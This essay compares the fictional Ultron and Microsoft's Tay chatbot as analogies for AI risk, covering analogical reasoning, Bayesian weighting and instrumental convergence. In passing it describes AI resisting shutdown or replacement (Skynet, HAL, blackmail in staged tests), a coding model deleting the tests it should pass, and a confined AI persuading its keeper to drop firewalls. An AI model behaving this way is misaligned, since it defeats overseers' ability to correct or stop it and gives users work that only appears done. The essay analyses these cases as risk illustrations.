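# Ultron and Tay as Comparisons for AI Risk: What They Get Right and Wrong

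## Ultron, Tay and how they entered talk of AI risk

Ultron is a fictional artificial intelligence (AI) from Marvel's comics and films, a defence system that sets out to exterminate humanity, which its makers wanted it to protect. Tay was a real chatbot, a program that converses in text. Microsoft put it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down within 16 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. People who write about the dangers of AI have used Ultron as an example of a machine that escapes control and turns on its makers, and Tay as an example of one that picks up the worst habits of the people around it. Hardly anyone discusses the two together, although Ultron reached cinemas less than a year before Tay's launch and the stories people tell about them are more alike than the cases themselves.

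### Ultron on screen and in the comics

Ultron is best known from *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, Joss Whedon's 2015 film, which took about $1.4 billion at the box office. Tony Stark, a rich inventor and one of the superheroes called the Avengers, wants a program that will defend the planet. He and the scientist Bruce Banner find an artificial intelligence inside the gem of a captured sceptre and use it to finish the program without telling their colleagues. Ultron wakes up unexpectedly and concludes that saving the Earth means eradicating humanity. It attacks Stark's AI assistant, J.A.R.V.I.S., and then the Avengers, escapes, and builds itself better bodies and an army of drones. It finally plans to cause extinction by lifting a large part of a city into the sky and dropping it. The Avengers steal the most advanced of the new bodies and load J.A.R.V.I.S. into it, creating Vision, a synthetic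 being who takes their side. They break up the falling city, and Vision destroys the last drone.

Roy Thomas and John Buscema created Ultron for the comics in 1968. In their version, the inventor is another Avenger, Hank Pym, who models the robot on his own brain patterns, and there is no alien gem or plan for world peace. The robot develops a mind of its own, rebels, and hypnotises Pym into forgetting that it ever existed. It then rebuilds itself several times, so readers first meet it under its own name as Ultron-5.

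In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, a 2015 essay named after the film, Ventura points out that the inventor means well in both versions. Ventura reads the character as a product of its decade. Ultron appeared in the same year as HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, when many intellectuals feared that industrial technology as a whole was out of anyone's control. On this reading, Ultron first stood for technology in general, including weapons and pollution. Ventura also notes that the film's remedy is odd, since the heroes respond to losing control of one AI by making another. The Avengers fight each other over that decision, and Banner remarks that they are caught in a loop.

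Ultron returned in October 2026, again played by James Spader, in *VisionQuest*, an eight-part series on Disney+. Vision now holds Ultron prisoner inside his own mind, where it appears as a genial bearded man. For half the series Ultron is mostly a comic figure, and George (2026), in *VisionQuest Episode 5 Review*, complained that it was closer to a sitcom neighbour than to a villain. That changes in the fifth episode. Vision has lost control of his body to Ultron and needs it back to rescue his son. Ultron persuades him to take down the firewalls that keep it off the internet. In the finale Ultron gets a new body, tries again to wipe out humanity, and relents when Vision talks to it about grief.

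The middle of that plot, in which a confined system talks its keeper into letting it out, is closer to what AI researchers have worried about than anything in the film. That scenario is an old thought experiment in the field, though no researchers propose a conversation about grief as the safeguard.

### Tay in outline

Microsoft's research and Bing search teams developed Tay. The company aimed it at people aged 18 to 24, according to the German broadcaster DW, and gave it the manner of a 19-year-old American girl. On Tay's Twitter profile, Microsoft promised that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. The company had some reason for confidence because a similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, had held more than 40 million conversations since 2014, apparently without serious trouble.

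At first Tay imitated internet slang, turned users' photographs into jokes and could not follow most conversations beyond a single exchange. Ingram (2016) reported the next day, in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, that within hours it was denying the Holocaust and abusing a well-known game developer. Other posts blamed Jews for the attacks of 11 September 2001 or called feminism a cancer. Users had told the bot to repeat some of these statements, but not all of them. Tay had posted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended the account.

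The company first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". On 25 March its head of research, Peter Lee, published an apology (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Five days later Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during a test. The bot posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, got stuck telling people several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest, and went offline for good. Microsoft released a successor, Zo, in December.

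### How the press made them into warnings

People were already arguing about dangerous AI when the film opened. In late 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk had called AI probably the biggest existential threat. The physicist Stephen Hawking had put his name to an article on its risks, also in 2014, and in January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he agreed with Musk. Marvel's film gave journalists the picture they needed to go with these warnings.

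Zehr (2015), in *'Avengers: Age of Ultron' and the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, did exactly this on 1 May, the day the film opened in the United States. Zehr presents Ultron as the extreme case of AI gone wrong, asks how fictional the conflict is, and answers by citing the three names and one piece of research, a Google DeepMind program that had learned to play arcade games, more than half of them at better than human level. Zehr believes the program carried lessons from one game to the next, "basically thinking on its own", and is therefore relevant to whether an AI could go rogue. This overstates the result, because DeepMind's researchers used one learning method throughout but trained a separate network for each game, so nothing learned in Boxing was used in Video Pinball. Zehr prefers less capable machines that leave part of the work to people.

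*Bow Down Humans! Could an Evil AI Like Ultron Become Our Master?*, a Motion Picture Association piece from around the time of the film's release, reports the views of three people. James Barrat, a documentary-maker who had written a book on the end of the human era, said viewers should be scared. He argued that a machine far cleverer than people would probably have a drive to survive and would gather resources for its goals, and that nobody could unplug it because it would exist in the cloud. He also thought Hollywood had made people take the issue less seriously, because audiences know that the humans will win. Two AI researchers at the University of Washington disagreed with him about the danger. Hannaneh Hajishirzi did not expect AI to turn evil, and thought an AI able to act against its designers was at least 25 years away. Daniel Weld found it far-fetched that a system would "come up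 with free will, motivation and try to hurt us", and worried more about biotechnology or an asteroid.

Hajishirzi and Weld reject a different idea from the one Barrat describes. They reject the malicious machine shown in the film, whereas Barrat's machine has no malice and resists being unplugged because it has something to finish. Asking how scared to be of "a real-life Ultron" conflates the two ideas. The two sides did disagree about the pace of the technology, and Weld's view on that has aged badly. He said 99.9 percent of what people can do was beyond computers because it takes nuanced judgement, but language models now do a good deal of that work.

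Tay became a warning much faster, in about a day, and in language borrowed from the cinema. On 24 March, Ingram described the bot as turning "to the dark side", a phrase from *Star Wars*, and the technology site Motherboard called it the "AI of all our nightmares". On 27 March, *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In its heading, Scherer raised the legal question of who is responsible "when a machine learns to be evil?" His tone was light, and he called the affair the most entertaining AI news of the week, but a chatbot that had insulted people was now being discussed on a site devoted to much larger dangers.

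Tay has since also appeared in a more sober setting, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems. Its entry *Incident 6* records the release, the offensive posts and the removal in one sentence. Ultron is fictional and can have no such entry, which affects how much weight either example can bear.

### The plot they share

One writer, Martinez, paired them in *Daughter of Ultron*, an article for a Brazilian technology site. The article opens with Ultron "absorbing the internet" and deciding that world peace requires the end of humanity. Martinez calls this absurd, then says that something like it has just happened at Microsoft, and blames trolls and bigots for spoiling the experiment. Others came close to the comparison without naming Ultron. The Mary Sue's *Microsoft's Youth-Focused Chatbot Learned Racism From the Internet*, published the day after Tay's launch,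 ends with the joke that if AI ever turns on us, it will probably have learned to do so online.

In all these accounts, a well-meaning maker builds a machine that turns bad after it encounters what people have written or said. The plot is attractive because it makes the machine a mirror of humanity and gives the reader someone to blame. It fits the film reasonably well but hardly fits the comics, where Pym's robot is modelled on one man's brain. Even the film's Ultron and Tay are less alike than they seem. Ultron studies humanity and passes judgement on it, while Tay produced phrases that resembled what users were sending it, and nothing suggests it had any view of humanity to act on.

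Martinez shows how easily a writer can move from Tay to Ultron. After describing a bot that posts insults, he wonders whether it might next have broken into a mobile robot and gone out killing people, and he considers it lucky that Microsoft switched it off in time. But Tay could only write short messages and caption pictures.

### Terms for what follows

*Superintelligence* means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that outdid the best mathematicians, lawyers and generals at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess. Barrat was talking about superintelligence, and Tay was far from that level.

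*Alignment* means that an AI system aims at what its makers or users intend. A system that aims at something else is *misaligned*. For example, if a programmer asks an AI to fix some software so that it passes its tests, and the AI deletes the tests, it has followed the wording of the request but not its purpose. Ultron fails in the same way on a much larger scale, because he is built to keep the peace and tries to do it by wiping out humanity.

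A *rogue AI* acts against the people meant to control it, whereas *misuse* is people using an AI to do harm. Ultron is clearly a rogue AI. In its first statement, Microsoft treated Tay as a case of misuse. Whether that understates the company's responsibility is a separate question.

Barrat's remarks about survival and resources express in plain words the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals. A system built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Both therefore have a reason to gather resources and stay on, whatever their makers intended.

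The remaining terms concern language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, such as "Paris" after "the capital of France is". The collection includes encyclopaedias, film reviews and stories about murderous robots. *Post-training* is further training that shapes how the model behaves as an assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate as helpful and discouraging insults. A *persona* is the character the model plays in its answers, such as a polite assistant or a pirate. Training makes each persona more or less likely to appear.

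Tay predates this recipe. It had a persona in an older sense, because people wrote one for it. The Mary Sue noted that Tay's website listed its sources as filtered public data and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians.

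## What an analogy can show about AI

Anyone who uses Ultron or Tay to make a point about future AI is arguing by analogy. Ultron or Tay is the *source case*, which is familiar, and advanced AI is the *target case*, which the speaker wants to explain. The speaker reasons that the source has features A and B and the target has feature A, so the target probably has feature B too. For example, someone might argue that Tay picked up phrases from the public and became abusive, so newer chatbots, which also learn from text the public wrote, will probably become abusive too.

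Good and bad arguments both fit this form, so the form alone cannot show which kind this one is.

### What makes an analogy strong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a good example from pharmacology. In 1934 a researcher named Schaumann was testing whether compounds that resembled morphine relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. Schaumann guessed that it might also dull pain, and tests on animals and then people proved him right. The philosopher Thomas Reid had used the same form of argument in 1785 to suggest that other planets might be inhabited, because they orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on their axes, and in several cases have moons. Reid's argument is much weaker than Schaumann's, even though it lists more similarities.

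Counting likenesses does not settle much. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy as a table, with the source (here, Tay) in one column and the target (a current chatbot) in the other. The known likenesses are the *positive analogy* and the known differences are the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* is everything true of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target, and the argument's conclusion comes from it. The positive analogy includes the fact that Tay and a current chatbot both draw on human writing and talk to the public. The negative analogy includes the current system's ability to write and run software, which Tay lacked. Whether the current system will fail for the same reason as Tay belongs to the neutral analogy until someone investigates.

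Hesse's main requirement is that the features in the source column be linked to each other, and she wanted the link to be causal. She also held that the target must not lack anything essential to that link. For instance, physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid, and on Hesse's account that analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved. A difference that damages an analogy in this way is a *disanalogy*. Other differences may not matter. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding between different things, whether or not the things look alike. Ultron's metal body is therefore no objection to comparing it with software.

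The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the causal requirement too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory and inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve. He did not treat the list as proof, and ended with "Let the experiment be made." Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher, proposes a looser requirement than Hesse's. The arguer must spell out how A and B are connected in the source, causally or otherwise, and then check whether anything known about the target breaks that connection.

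Tay can at least be tested this way, because a real mechanism connected the public's messages to the bot's posts, and an engineer with access could find out what it was. Ultron moves from wanting peace to wanting extermination because the screenwriter, Joss Whedon, chose that plot. He could have had Ultron decide to fund diplomats instead, and the film would have been no less accurate about AI.

### Illustration, possibility and likelihood

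Speakers use analogies for at least three jobs, and a case that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

The least demanding use of an analogy is to illustrate a claim that the speaker argues for on other grounds. For example, someone who has explained instrumental convergence might add that Ultron, too, builds itself better bodies and an army. The argument doesn't depend on the film, so a listener who hasn't seen it can still follow. An invented case can illustrate a claim as well as a real one, and sometimes better, because its author can leave out distractions. But listeners may mistake the illustration for the argument. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, an online collection of such comparisons, gives the example of telling someone that AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, after which the conversation may turn to cigarettes.

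A single real incident can show that something is possible for systems of the same kind. Tay showed that a large company with experience of chatbots could release one that denied the Holocaust. A film cannot show that an event is possible in the real world, because films can also depict impossible events such as time travel. But a film can expose a gap in an instruction. "Protect the Earth" does not by itself forbid removing the people who live on it, and a viewer can see this without finding the plot believable.

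The hardest thing to show with an analogy is that something is *likely*. A real incident can provide some evidence, but only if the speaker asks what else might have caused it and how it came to be the example. According to *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, anyone who uses a comparison as evidence must cover its whole reference class, meaning all the cases of that kind, rather than pick the favourable ones. Even real history may provide too little evidence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear weapons, notes a warning by the researchers Zaidi and Dafoe that such lessons rest on a single case and a possibly biased record. An invented case is even weaker evidence because nobody observed it.

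### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the first to warn about superintelligence. More than half the time, when he raised the subject, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that responding with fiction is a mistake even when nobody believes the story is a prophecy. *Fictional evidence* is an invented story treated as if it were an observed event.

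Part of his case is that storytellers and forecasters have different aims. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots, but it would not make a very entertaining film.

More fundamentally, Yudkowsky argues that a story cannot express uncertainty. A forecaster can give an outcome a 30 percent chance, but a novelist has to choose one outcome. His parody of a story that keeps the probabilities has a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 percent. *Age of Ultron* also had to settle on specific details, and each one, from the gem to the falling city, makes the whole scenario less probable. Viewers nevertheless remember the scenario as a single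 thing called Ultron, and can then ask whether "Ultron" will happen.

He explains this in terms of information. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to single out one scenario from 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely ones. After 98 bits only four are left, and choosing among them takes just two more. Nearly all the evidence is needed to find the few candidates worth discussing. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step, because a scriptwriter chose the candidate.

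Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such enhancements and did not seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing over details of a fictional person. The example showed only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, and he may or may not have meant it as a forecast.

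This is a strong argument against drawing conclusions from stories, but stories can still be useful in other ways. *Learning from counterfactuals*, a later essay, describes what the writer Wei Dai calls fictional insight, in which a story gives a reader a new idea. One reader gave an example in a reply to Yudkowsky. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. People harm themselves by eating ice cream and climbing rocks, so a robot that took the law literally would have to lock everyone in a padded cell. Asimov's story prompted the thought, but the conclusion follows from the wording of the law.

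Yudkowsky says the worst harm of remembered fictions is that they stop people from thinking for themselves. He cites no study of film audiences to support this psychological claim.

### Barnett's case against most comparisons

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, extends the suspicion from films to nearly every comparison in the field. He lists ten, including nuclear weapons, an engineered virus, a superior alien species, the sorcerer's apprentice and *The Terminator*. He argues that these analogies establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave, yet leave listeners feeling that they have a model of how AI behaves.

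Barnett's best example comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who likened training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why Cotra did not choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows misalignment is logically possible. But the chimpanzee is no better than the dog as evidence of how likely misalignment is, and the choice between them mostly reflects what the speaker already thought. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas's survey for the institute LawAI, identifies 55 ways of framing AI that a speaker could choose from, including as a brain, a tool and a weapon.

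Barnett would rather people argued directly from how AI systems work. If they must use comparisons as evidence, he wants them to first collect every relevant case, including those that don't support their view, and work out a base rate.

In reply to Barnett's post, David Manheim objected that the systems in question do not exist yet, so Barnett has no direct view of them either. Barnett had called his optimistic picture a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but Manheim answered that this was reasoning by analogy "with extra steps", and that an open analogy at least lets everyone see what the argument is. Another commenter noticed that Barnett's picture, in which AIs are born into society and shaped by the people around them, is reassuring because it resembles raising children. Barnett replied that he had labelled that passage an evocative picture, not an argument.

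Manheim is right that extrapolation, like analogy, is an inference from a source to a target. But extrapolation starts from today's AI, which resembles future AI in far more of the ways that matter than a chimpanzee does, and researchers can run experiments on it. This favours Barnett's position, and does so more strongly as the available systems become more capable.

A stronger objection is that an analogy is good or bad only in relation to a particular point, so it makes no sense to accept all comparisons with chimpanzees and reject all comparisons with dogs. Future AI resembles aliens in some respects and pets in others. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and readers accept the comparison even though fields cannot be plucked. Barnett agreed with much of this, but said that in his experience audiences who worry about AI object far more to the comparison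 with domestic animals than to the one with aliens. Chris Leong suggested that anyone who offers an analogy should also present a plausible rival and explain why the first is better, an approach that fits both positions.

The reply most relevant to Ultron came from a commenter called skluug, whose comparison with *The Terminator* was on Barnett's list. Skluug argued that it did not belong there because the film "is just literally about an AI going rogue" and is not really an analogy. This is correct, and it applies equally to Ultron. But a literal portrayal only illustrates the hypothesis. Although chimpanzees are less like an AI than Ultron is, they are better evidence because they are real.

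### A film and an incident in numbers

Bayes' rule makes it possible to put a size on the difference between a film and an incident. In its simplest form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change our confidence in the hypothesis.

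All the numbers in this example are invented. The hypothesis is that AI systems trained in the ordinary way tend to acquire aims their makers did not intend, and it starts with a probability of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a studio releases a film like *Age of Ultron*. Studios make films about murderous robots whether or not the hypothesis is true, so let the chance of such a film be 95 percent if it is true and 94 percent if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio of these two chances, about 1.01, raises the probability to 20.2 percent.

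Now suppose the evidence is an incident instead of the film, and a company's chatbot publicly acts against the company's wishes. Ordinary carelessness could also cause this, so we can assume the incident has a 60 percent chance of happening if the failure is real and a 30 percent chance if it is not. The ratio of these chances is 2, so the odds become 2 to 4 and the probability is 33.3 percent. The table adds two more cases, and each row starts again from odds of 1 to 4.

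| Evidence (all figures invented) | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One film | 1.01 | 1.01 to 4 | 20.2% |
| Ten films, counted as independent | 1.10 | 1.10 to 4 | 21.6% |
| One incident | 2 | 2 to 4 | 33.3% |
| One incident and one trouble-free chatbot | 1.4 | 1.4 to 4 | 25.9% |

The figure for ten films is too generous, since filmmakers copy one another. By Barnett's demand for a complete set of cases, anyone who counts Tay should also count Xiaoice, its apparently trouble-free predecessor in China. The last row includes Xiaoice with a ratio of 0.7, which removes more than half of the increase. Tay's ratio of 2 is also disputable, and a sceptic who believes that Tay teaches nothing about advanced AI would give it a ratio of 1.

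The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further worry philosophers have about treating analogies as evidence. An analogy usually rearranges facts that people already know, so it gives them nothing new to update on. One answer, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is that analogies matter before any updating, because they can show that a hypothesis is serious enough to deserve starting odds at all. In the example, a comparison with other technologies might help someone arrive at starting odds of 1 to 4. The Tay incident is different because it was new information when it happened, but people whose odds already reflect it should not raise them again each time a speaker brings it up.

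### Whether the stories are common because the danger is plausible

One objection to the ratio of 1.01 is that people may tell so many stories about rogue AI because the danger is plausible. In that case, the stories do carry information about the danger.

Readers do learn about the real world from fiction. A philosopher writing for the blog Aesthetics for Birds explains that a story can make a claim about the actual world, relying on readers to know how closely the story is supposed to match it. Science fiction has also made some correct predictions. One of Yudkowsky's commenters recalled that Arthur C. Clarke anticipated satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, and John Brunner anticipated computer worms. The same commenter pointed out that people remember these predictions but forget the failed ones, such as space pirates who navigated by slide rule.

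But the stories count as evidence only if people would tell more of them when the danger is real than when it is not, and that is hard to believe. The story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop, is much older than the computer. People evidently enjoy stories about servants that escape control, whether or not anyone can build one. Ultron had been in Marvel's comics since 1968, so the state of AI research isn't needed to explain its appearance in a 2015 film. Bostrom's remark about extinction films is also a problem for the objection, because if plausibility decided which films were made, more of them would end suddenly, with nobody left.

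The objection is stronger when the author knows the subject and has thought hard about it. The evidence is then the author's reasons, which readers can weigh without the plot.

It is also a mistake to dismiss the danger because it sounds like a film. If studios would make these films whether or not the danger is real, the films are not evidence for or against it.

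## Why Ultron turns on humanity, and whether a real AI would

Ultron illustrates the danger of AI well only if it turns on people for the sort of reason that might lead a real system to do the same. In Joss Whedon's film, it has two reasons. Stark builds it to keep the peace, and it decides that peace requires killing nearly everyone. It also hates Stark, roughly as an angry teenager hates a father.

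Both reasons appear in the scene where Ultron wakes up. Zhangyue, a Chinese e-book site, carries a chapter of a novelisation in which J.A.R.V.I.S. tells the new program what it is for, and Ultron correctly repeats that it is a peacekeeping program created to help the Avengers. Images of war race past while a recording of Stark saying "Peace in our time" plays, and Ultron finds them too much. But it also complains that having no body feels wrong and wants to know why J.A.R.V.I.S. calls Stark "sir", before tearing J.A.R.V.I.S. apart.

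### How an order to keep the peace could go wrong

Most popular accounts explain Ultron's turn on humanity by the order it was given and leave out the role of its father. In the Disney+ synopsis, Ultron vows to achieve world peace through mass extinction. Confusing Middle's blog post *Examining the AI Threat in Avengers* (2026) calls Ultron perfectly aligned with its stated goal and catastrophically misaligned with human values. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* connects the plot to what Nick Bostrom calls *perverse instantiation*, in which an AI satisfies its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. For example, an AI asked to make people smile paralyses their faces into a grin.

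Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment, explained the mechanism in Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"*. He used the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the workshop, but it isn't rebelling. Mickey wants the cauldron full, and pouring in more water makes it more certain that it is.

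Suppose the broom's score is the probability that the cauldron is full. When the water reaches the brim, the broom is only 99 percent sure, because there might be a leak it has not noticed. Another hundred buckets raise this to 99.9 percent. The gain is tiny, but the score doesn't count the wet floor, so a broom that maximises the score keeps fetching water. If Mickey took off five points for a flood, the broom would stop at the brim. He would then need a deduction for everything else he cares about but had not thought to mention.

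For Ultron, the result of the same exercise depends heavily on how "peace" is measured. Suppose Stark had told the program to minimise a number, and it was choosing among three plans. The figures are again invented, except for the 2015 world population of about seven billion.

| Number to minimise | Leave people alone | Guard them with drones forever | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars under way in 2100 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
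| People killed by violence before 2100 | 10 million | 2 million | 7 billion |

Extinction scores best on the first measure and by far the worst on the second. The outcome depends on how the order is written, so it is too simple to say, as many viewers do, that Ultron follows it to its logical conclusion. One careless version leads to extinction, while a more careful one leads to permanent rule by drones, since neither measure gives any weight to freedom. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, also warns of this milder failure. It says that a well-meaning superintelligence that did not grasp how much people value their autonomy might decide that a life on hallucinogenic drugs was best for them.

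Bostrom's own examples are more extreme. In one, an AI whose goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the solar system, including the people in it, into a computer. The example depends on a superintelligence that wants nothing except the answer, but a system can do a task very well without having that task as its only final goal.

### Whether Ultron misunderstands

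In a common version of this story, the machine is too literal. *Mini-megalomaniac AI is already all around us*, a sceptical 2015 article in The Conversation, calls Ultron's reasoning "death-by-logic". It compares Ultron to a computer that prefers a stopped clock to one running two seconds slow, because the stopped clock is exactly right twice a day. The article adds that real AI systems handle uncertainty far better than that.

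The dialogue doesn't support this reading. When Ultron first confronts the Avengers, it tells them, "I know you mean well, but you just didn't think it through." It understands what they wanted but thinks they were wrong to want it. In lines collected on the *Ultron* page of TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, it complains that they want to protect the world without letting it change. Shmoop's study guide *Ultron (James Spader)* also quotes it asking how humanity can be saved "if it's not allowed to evolve".

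A misquotation has encouraged the literal reading. Popular Science quotes Ultron as saying that the only path to peace is "your extinction", and takes this to mean all humans. In the version of the speech on TV Tropes, Ultron says "the Avengers' extinction". At that point it has decided to remove one armed group that it considers a cause of conflict. It later plans to kill most of humanity, and decides to kill everyone only after the Avengers have stolen the body it was making for itself.

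Bostrom never assumed that a superintelligence would misunderstand what people meant. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group notes on his book, considers the objection that such a clever machine would know what its programmers intended. The answer given there is that it would know, but its goal would be to produce smiles, not to do what its programmers had in mind.

Ultron differs somewhat from Bostrom's AI, which keeps the goal it was given, however silly, because Ultron debates what its goal should be and changes it. By the end, as TV Tropes notes, Stark's "peace in our time" has become "peace in my time". The verdict in Confusing Middle that Ultron is perfectly aligned with its stated goal might fit the first half of the film, but not the second.

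The right fix depends on which diagnosis is correct. If Ultron misread its order, Stark needed a smarter machine, and progress in AI will tend to make such accidents rarer. If it understood the order but was pursuing something else, a smarter machine would have been worse. Bostrom told Popular Science that a system must not only learn human values but also be built so that it is motivated to pursue them. If Ultron understood the order, considered it and rejected it, even perfect wording would not have helped, and Stark would have needed a machine that accepted correction from people it disagreed with.

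Language models have made the misreading story harder to believe. A current chatbot will say that an order to protect the Earth does not permit killing everyone on it. AISafety.info's *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment* reports that some people take this grasp of intent as a sign that the danger is smaller, and that the field is still arguing about it. They have a point, since a developer who wants a system to aim at what people mean can now at least refer to something the system represents well. But a correct answer shows only that the system knows what people mean, not that it will act accordingly. A coding model that deletes the tests it was supposed to pass may be able to explain why its user would object.

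### The case for indifference

AI researchers usually object to Ultron's hatred of Stark, arguing that the danger comes from indifference rather than malice. Eden states this almost in those words as one of his main conclusions, and says that nearly every serious author on the subject has taken pains to reject the idea of a robot uprising. His examples show people harming animals without malice. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because customers like bacon, hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to, and motorway builders destroy the ants in their path without having anything against them.

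*Instrumental Convergence*, a page that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote to accompany their book on superintelligence, sets out the two premises. The first is the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a superintelligence could in principle have any final goal, so great intelligence does not guarantee good intentions. They add that with current methods its makers could neither choose the goal nor predict it well. The second is instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI needs to survive and have resources whatever its goal, much as drivers need fuel wherever they are going. People are an obstacle to both because they might switch the AI off, and because they occupy matter and energy it could use.

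People might also build a second superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this would give the first one an urgent reason to act against them. "Indifference" is a slightly odd name for this attitude, because such a machine would watch people very closely even though it didn't care what happened to them.

A sceptic can accept the orthogonality thesis and reply that it only describes which goals are possible. Possible goals include kind, spiteful and strange ones, and developers don't choose among them at random. They train a system on human writing, reward the behaviour they like, and test the result before they release it. Soares expects this to fail. He points out that natural selection rewarded only the spread of genes, yet the people it produced invented birth control. The comparison shows that rewarding one thing can create a mind that wants another. But it is a single case, and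 developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect a system and rework it before release. Researchers have to study trained systems to find out how far their goals stray from the intended ones.

To illustrate instrumental convergence, suppose a system has an 80 percent chance of reaching its goal if it stays on and a 10 percent chance if someone switches it off. Whatever the goal is, being switched off lowers its chance by 70 percentage points, so it has a reason to resist if resisting would lower its chance by less than that. Sceptics reply that the 70 points come from assumptions. A program that has to translate one letter gains nothing by surviving once the letter is done, and a program whose replacement will carry on the same work loses very little by being switched off. Yudkowsky and Soares' argument about resources likewise depends on open-ended preferences that no finite amount of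 anything would satisfy. Eden, who endorses the correction, notes that a well-known 2008 argument by Steve Omohundro for a drive to self-preservation covers only systems that improve themselves and maximise a utility function, and only in particular circumstances such as a free market.

The Conversation made the simpler objection that nobody had any reason to make software that finds the nearest Italian restaurant feel threatened. This was fair in 2015, and it still is for restaurant finders. The objection is much weaker for AI agents that work toward a goal for hours and may read that someone plans to replace them. In Anthropic's staged tests, some models in that position have resorted to blackmail. Giving an AI only modest goals would avoid much of the problem, and Bostrom lists this among the possible safeguards. But somebody would have to choose to do this, and customers tend to want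 systems that get more done.

### What Skynet wants

People who argue that a dangerous AI would be indifferent to humans, rather than hate them, usually cite *The Terminator* as a story that gets this wrong. In a podcast interview in March 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said AI risk didn't look much like the film, and made fun of stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". Sam Harris, interviewing Yudkowsky in 2018, dismissed the "Hollywood scenario" of AIs that become spontaneously malicious. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that nobody sane on his side of the argument thought computer chips would defy physics and acquire a desire to be nasty, and that everything in the theory was supposed to be cause and effect.

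skluug, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, went back to the scripts and found no loathing in them. In the first film a character explains that Skynet, a defence network, became intelligent and "saw all people as a threat". In the second, Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back. skluug suspects that the critics were thinking of *The Matrix*, where a program does give a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

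skluug is right about the text. Eden makes the same mistake as Piper and Harris when he calls Skynet malevolent. He praises *2001* for a subtler and more rational AI, but HAL kills the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which is hardly different from what Skynet does.

skluug goes a little too far in calling this a plot about instrumental convergence. That thesis makes survival a means to some further goal, and neither of the quoted speeches gives Skynet one. It might want to carry on defending the country, or it might just want to live. Still, the dispute is about a film and not about AI. skluug and Yudkowsky both expect a dangerous machine to attack people because they are in its way, and they disagree about whether that is what audiences saw.

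### The same test for Ultron

At first Ultron seems to resemble Skynet, which attacks when people try to shut it down. Ultron destroys J.A.R.V.I.S. just after he suggests that it shut down for a moment and while he is trying to alert Stark. It later says that J.A.R.V.I.S. was a good guy and that killing him would not have been its first choice, as if he had simply been in the way. But when Banner examines the wreckage, he sees rage, not strategy.

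The attack on the Avengers is similar. Ultron has a sound instrumental reason to strike first, because they are the people most likely to stop it. But interrupting their party to lecture them serves no instrumental purpose, and neither does telling them that they are unworthy because they are all killers, a line in Shmoop's collection.

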